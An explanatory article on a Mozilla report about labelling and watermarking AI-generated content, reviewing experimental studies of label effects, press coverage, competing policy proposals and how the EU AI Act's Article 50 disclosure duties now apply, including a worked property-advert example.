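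All of those images were misleading, so the study could not show how labels affect honest content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge true and false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they weren't. But labels made participants more likely to doubt true claims with AI-generated images and to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. In a real feed, the net effect would depend on how often AI-generated images accompany false claims.

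Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran the experiment closest to the election fake, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe, in either a real recording or a deepfake, and then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table gives the average ratings in the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants.

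| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group, which saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, gave an average of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. But participants who received a warning and believed that the video was fake still rated the official guiltier (0.43) than the control group did. Warnings also reduced the effect of the real video, so a guilty politician could gain by calling a genuine recording a deepfake. The evidence is limited by the small groups, which had only 34 to 48 members each. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that the fictional setting may have led people to treat the video as part of the story.

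Results for text are mixed. In the experiment for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or intention to share. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if it is real. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy in a representative sample of UK adults. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study of science content in which labels could raise the credibility of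 misinformation and lower trust in correct information.

Honest advertisers may also lose some of their audience by labelling. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform required disclosure, and ran experiments. They found that disclosure reduced engagement because viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports a similar result from Copenhagen Business School, with the strongest effect for emotional content. However, Wittenberg and colleagues found no clear drop in people's willingness to share misleading posts when those posts carried a plain AI label. The studies used different material and measures, but together they suggest that a plain label could reduce engagement more for honest creators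 than for deceptive ones.

These results fit a "low" rating for labels, if "low" means a small benefit rather than none. They don't support the higher rating for hidden marks, because none of these experiments tested hidden marks. A hidden mark that leads only to a label can't help a viewer more than the label does. Any extra benefit has to come from labelling more of the synthetic content or blocking some of it.

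### The practical recommendations

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh recommend prioritising standardised, tamper-resistant machine-readable marks and efficient detectors. They argue that labels shift responsibility to users who already have too much information, but they also say that labels suit social media and that hidden marks alone would not. Their position is best read as asking AI companies to add hidden marks and platforms to read them and show a label. The upload test suggests that platforms are now the weaker part of this arrangement, since most of the files arrived with a readable signal.

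*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) accepts hidden marks for fully automated output, such as posts by bots, but not for work that people and AI produce together. For joint work, it recommends explaining how and why someone used AI and who checked the result. Such an explanation is closer to Molavi Vasse'i's own idea of meaningful transparency than a mark that says only "AI", but it takes more effort from both creator and reader.

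Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also want unbiased detectors to be widely available under a global standard, and suggest exploring open-source watermarking. Both ideas involve the same trade-off between openness and security as publishing the key to Aaronson's watermark.

*In Transparency We Trust?* strongly emphasises user education, since many people do not know what a label or watermark implies. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people doubt a real video, so it would be better to teach people what a label means, what its absence does not prove, and where to check a file.

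In Molavi Vasse'i's work at Mozilla, "Slow AI" means putting more research and money into technology with social responsibility built in. A company would, for example, test its labels and detectors before releasing a generator. Even a simple test would catch some failures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible watermarks on the image and video from one company, Luma, but no signal that their detection tools could read.

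Finally, they want limits on how closely providers track creators. A file can show that AI replaced a face without recording the editor's name or every step of the work, and that disclosure would be enough for most audiences.

### Reception

Mozilla (2024) said in its press release that researchers had evaluated seven methods and that none had received a "good" appraisal, but the report contains only two ratings, one for each kind of disclosure. The press release also said that popular methods "perform" low or fair at best, which could easily suggest a laboratory test. The Washington Examiner went further and wrote that the report had assessed seven tools "through a series of tests and academic reviews", although there were no tests. The Examiner and SiliconANGLE also gave the rating for human-facing disclosure as "poor" instead of "low".

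Other coverage was more accurate about the argument. WorkLife's *Watermarking AI content doesn't go far enough, researchers warn* (2024), a story from its sister publication Digiday, repeated the warning that technical fixes could distract from wider problems such as targeted political advertising. Price (2024) summarised the report fairly for the publishers' association Digital Content Next, but the headline, *Not disclosing AI-generated content negatively impacts trust*, states as a finding something that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh never measured. Writers covering the report mostly repeated the ratings without asking how the researchers had reached them. Feizi's doubts about watermarks, in the Examiner, came closest to a challenge.

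Few scholarly works appear to cite the report. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite about 60 works in their review of earlier research on AI labels, but not this one. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an analysis of the policy debate, concludes, like the report, that no tool is a complete solution. It adds that AI companies have little commercial reason to adopt disclosure without outside pressure.

### The case for voluntary labels on all content

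*Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), a report from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, identifies many of the same weaknesses in labeling but opposes mandatory AI labels. It does not cite Mozilla's research. Lisinska and Castro argue that bad actors can strip watermarks or use models that add none, so a missing watermark does not prove that content was made without AI. They also object to singling out AI, because people can make misleading content without it and most AI-generated content is harmless.

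Lisinska and Castro propose voluntary provenance labels for all digital content, whether a person or AI made it, through a standard such as C2PA. They reason that people may believe a harmful fake if its warning is missing, but they expect little damage if harmless content loses its record of origin. They also want laws that address specific harms. Political campaigns would have to disclose materially deceptive media that they knowingly distribute, whether or not it was made with AI, and laws against revenge porn would cover fake images.

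This addresses sexual deepfakes better than any label, because it targets the abuse itself. It could also help honest advertisers, whose labeled pictures would stand out less if human-made pictures carried labels too. It works less well for elections. A candidate's office could sign its own videos, but a bystander who films the candidate taking a bribe may be unable to sign the recording, or may lose the signature when a platform strips the metadata. If voters have learned to expect a record of origin, the candidate could more easily dismiss genuine evidence that lacks one.

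Lisinska and Castro see the support of Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft as a strength of C2PA. In Mozilla's press release, Molavi Vasse'i had warned against letting a coalition of companies like these become "gatekeepers of content integrity" and called for everyone affected to help create open standards.

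## The report's legal proposals and the EU AI Act

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wrote their report while the EU was finishing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and addressed many of their recommendations to lawmakers. The Act's rules on synthetic content now apply, so readers can check which recommendations match the law.

### Molavi Vasse'i's work on EU policy

Most of Molavi Vasse'i's policy work was research timed to the legislation. On the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency Projects* page, her project announced two questions about the draft Act. One was what "appropriate type and degree of transparency" meant in Article 13, which covers the information that companies must supply with high-risk systems, such as software for hiring. The other was how to label AI-generated content under Article 52, which became the subject of *In Transparency We Trust?*

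By April 2023, Molavi Vasse'i had also presented the first report to the European AI Alliance, where she had earlier looked for survey participants. She explained that she and McCrosky had done the research "in light of upcoming regulation". In the second report, she and Udoh thank Claire Pershan, Mozilla's EU Advocacy Lead, for connecting the transparency research with Mozilla's advocacy.

None of this shows that Molavi Vasse'i influenced the Act. The second report came out on 26 February 2024, and the draft of the Act it quotes, dated 2 February, already contained the duties to mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes. Her earlier research could have reached the negotiators in time, but Mozilla's accounts of the project do not show that it did.

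Mozilla's policy staff also took positions of their own, separate from her work. In November 2023, the Mozilla Foundation published Maximilian Gahntz's proposal for ending the deadlock over foundation models. Pershan commented on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla weighs in on Europe's very large platform designations*. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year*, which argues for open-source AI and transparency, appeared in August 2025, more than a year after Molavi Vasse'i's project ended.

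*This is not a system card*, a Mozilla Foundation post from summer 2023, cites the builder study as "our research", but it is unclear who wrote it. The post is therefore better evidence of how Mozilla used her ideas than of her own views on the DSA. Meta had just published 22 "system cards" on how Facebook and Instagram rank posts and said that everyone could use them. Mozilla replied that one set of information cannot serve everyone. Ordinary users had to piece the information together from many web pages and cope with terms such as "graph neural networks". Auditors needed far more detail. Regulators would not learn why some ranking factors counted more than others, which Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain.

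This applies meaningful transparency well, but Mozilla went too far in arguing that if information does not serve its purpose, an attempt at "transparency washing" is highly likely. Companies can also publish useless information because they are bad at explaining their systems.

### From Article 52 to Article 50

The EU renumbered the articles before adopting the Act, so the report's references no longer match the law.

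| Duty | Draft of February 2024 | Final Act | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | Article 52(1a) | Article 50(2) | Provider |
| Tell people that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated | Article 52(3) | Article 50(4) | Deployer |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

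The provider's duty to mark output covers images, audio, video and text, whether or not they could mislead anyone. The mark must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the material substantially unchanged. The European Commission also excludes source code, short sequences of symbols, and output that passes only between machines.

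The deployer's duty is narrower. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so a picture of a building can be a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Satire, fiction and art have their own disclosure rules. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly, no later than their first exposure to the content.

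The Act thus combines hidden marks on most AI output with visible disclosure of the content most likely to mislead.

### A furnished room in a property advert

If an estate agency uses an AI tool to add furniture to a photograph of an empty flat, the company that sells the tool is the provider. The furniture changes what the photograph shows, so the exception for standard editing probably does not apply, and the company must ensure that the picture has a machine-readable mark. Article 50(1) separately requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to let people know that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Gleiss Lutz considers room-staging tools to be outside that duty because they do not interact with people in the relevant sense.

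The agency is the deployer because it decides whether and how to use the tool. The European Commission does not treat an employee who edits the picture on the agency's instructions as a separate deployer. If the agency commissions an advert and leaves every decision about AI to an advertising firm, that firm is the deployer.

The agency must label the picture only if it is a deepfake. The flat is a real place and the result looks like an ordinary photograph. *When marketing meets GenAI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reproduces one of the Commission's examples of a deepfake, an AI-generated product image that could mislead customers about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it is. By analogy, the picture would almost certainly be a deepfake if the tool had removed a damp patch. The case is less clear if the tool has only added furniture. Buyers may realise that the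 sofa does not come with the flat, but if the tool draws the bed too small, they will think the bedroom is larger than it is.

*Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the deepfake rules apply even when nobody means to deceive, so good intentions would not exempt the agency. A careful agency would write "Furniture added with AI" on the picture or right beside it, because the provider's hidden mark does not replace that label.

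The agency then uploads the advert to a property portal, which is not a deployer if it only distributes other people's content. The European Commission strongly encourages such intermediaries to preserve marks, but a portal that strips them does not breach Article 50. The agency therefore has to make sure its label will be visible, for example through its contract with the portal. A homeowner who staged the same picture for a private sale might not be a deployer, although the tool's provider would still have to mark the picture.

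### The law in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave some providers more time. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that it postponed the marking duty in Article 50(2) until 2 December 2026 for generative systems on the market before 2 August. Newer systems had to comply from August. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that only Article 50(2) was delayed, so deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August.

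Both duties now cover old and new systems. Content in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Many older synthetic images will therefore stay unmarked.

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, by much longer. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The question from Molavi Vasse'i's project about the right type and degree of transparency will therefore matter little legally for at least another year.

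The Commission published its draft guidelines on Article 50 on 8 May 2026. It approved the content of the final version on 20 July, but the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would be formally adopted, and start to apply, only once every translation was ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian.

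Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists clarifications in the final version, including who the duties cover and how they apply to AI agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could therefore change the answer for the furnished room if a case reaches it.

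Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply, with one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate. The Commission also offers deployers a set of icons, similar to the standard icons that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had listed as a strength of visual labels.

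By 18 November 2026, the European Commission counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. The list does not include xAI or Midjourney, which had the lowest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Adobe is also missing, although it has long supported C2PA, so a company's absence does not show that it leaves its output unmarked.

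### Marking before it was compulsory

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide a useful baseline from before the duty applied in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They worked out how the Act would apply in four common arrangements between a model's developer and the company that offers it to users, then checked 50 widely used image generators for machine-readable marks and visible disclosure. They judged the machine-readable marking adequate in 19 of the 50 systems (38%) and the deepfake labelling adequate in four (8%). They also published their detection software.

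The figure for marking is good evidence that voluntary adoption was patchy. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that providers often want to let customers create content without any sign that AI made it. Companies that train their own large models have a reason to mark their output, since they want to keep synthetic material out of future training data, but a small company that builds an app on someone else's model has less to gain. Some marks are also hard for outsiders to verify. Meta, for example, said it used an invisible watermark but had not shared the model needed to detect it.

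The 8% is harder to interpret. Rijsbosch and colleagues assumed that a deepfake label had to be in the image itself, so a notice in the app would not count. They also described deployers as those who offer AI systems to end users, but the Commission's later guidelines place the labelling duty on whoever uses a system professionally, such as the estate agency. On the Commission's reading, a generator that adds no visible label may be legal. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many published deepfakes have labels.

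The September 2026 upload test, also led by Rijsbosch, is more recent but used a much smaller sample. Most of its files carried machine-readable signals. That would be a large improvement if the tools were comparable, but the researchers did not repeat the survey of 50 generators. The test also took place during the grace period for older systems, so it did not measure compliance with the duty as it now stands.

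### The proposals compared with the law

The Act adopts the proposal for mandatory disclosure. The Mozilla Foundation's press release for the second report quoted Molavi Vasse'i as saying that "voluntary requirements are not enough", with OpenAI's election standards as an example. The EU now backs its requirements with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh argued for mandatory labels partly because bad actors may refuse to label their content. This argument is weak because someone who refuses a voluntary label will probably ignore a mandatory one too.

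A better argument for a legal requirement is that honest companies may not mark their output if their competitors don't, which was one of OpenAI's worries about Aaronson's watermark. A company has much less to lose by marking its text when every provider has to.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted the main duty to fall where content is generated, and a further duty to fall on the platform that distributes it. The law adopts only the first, in Article 50(2). That duty applies to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, which leaves a gap for models that people download. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that a developer who releases only a model does not have to mark anything, although a company that builds an app on the model does.

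The AI Act puts no corresponding duty on platforms that only distribute content. The DSA partly covers this by requiring services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the systemic risks they create. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh write that the article requires such markings, but a platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They praise this flexibility and call for mandatory requirements in the same passage. The two are compatible if platforms must achieve a set result but can choose how, though the authorities then have to check the result. The platforms' patchy labelling in the upload test suggests that a clearer duty would be useful.

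The report's main example of a distribution problem is the spread of fake explicit images of Taylor Swift, which received 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the account that posted them. A duty to mark the images would have helped only if X had used the marks to find and remove them.

The proposal on regulatory sandboxes is the most original, and the Act adopts little of it. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting for trying out products or rules before full use. Article 57 of the Act provides for sandboxes where companies can develop and test AI systems, partly to help regulators learn from the evidence. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted to test the rules themselves, with citizens taking part. For instance, an authority might show several deepfake labels to ordinary viewers, measure what they understood, and revise the labelling requirement before enforcing it. The experiments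 on AI labels show that this is practical, since a label's wording measurably changed what people believed.

Article 57 does not require this. The closest equivalent is the drafting of the code, in which civil society organisations and academics took part alongside companies, but consulting organisations is different from observing how people respond to a label. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh also wanted lawmakers to be able to revise a rule without setting off a campaign for deregulation. Their concern was reasonable, whatever the reasons for the delay, because the EU reopened the AI Act within two years and postponed several of its main duties.

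"Legal tech" means software that helps people use or enforce the law. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh observed that governments and companies often use technology to enforce rules against citizens, as with upload filters, but rarely to protect them. The Act indirectly supports their legal tech proposal, because marks that software can detect make automated checks possible. The detection tool from Rijsbosch and colleagues shows how an authority or a consumer group could use these marks. However, Article 50 does not require authorities to run such checks, and it does not give citizens a tool for reporting unmarked content. Automated checks would work better for missing marks than for missing deepfake labels, because someone has to judge whether a picture would mislead people to decide if it needs a label.

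The last proposal was to develop ways to measure whether a rule succeeds. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust, which is a standard for the technology, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review periodically whether the list of systems in Article 50 needs changing. Neither sets a target for reducing harm, and Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh did not suggest specific measures either. The think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that disclosure under Article 50 is necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI systems. If that is right, counting signatories or marked files can show whether companies comply, but not whether the rule works. For property adverts, a better measure would be whether buyers who see the label arrive at a viewing with a more accurate idea of the flat.
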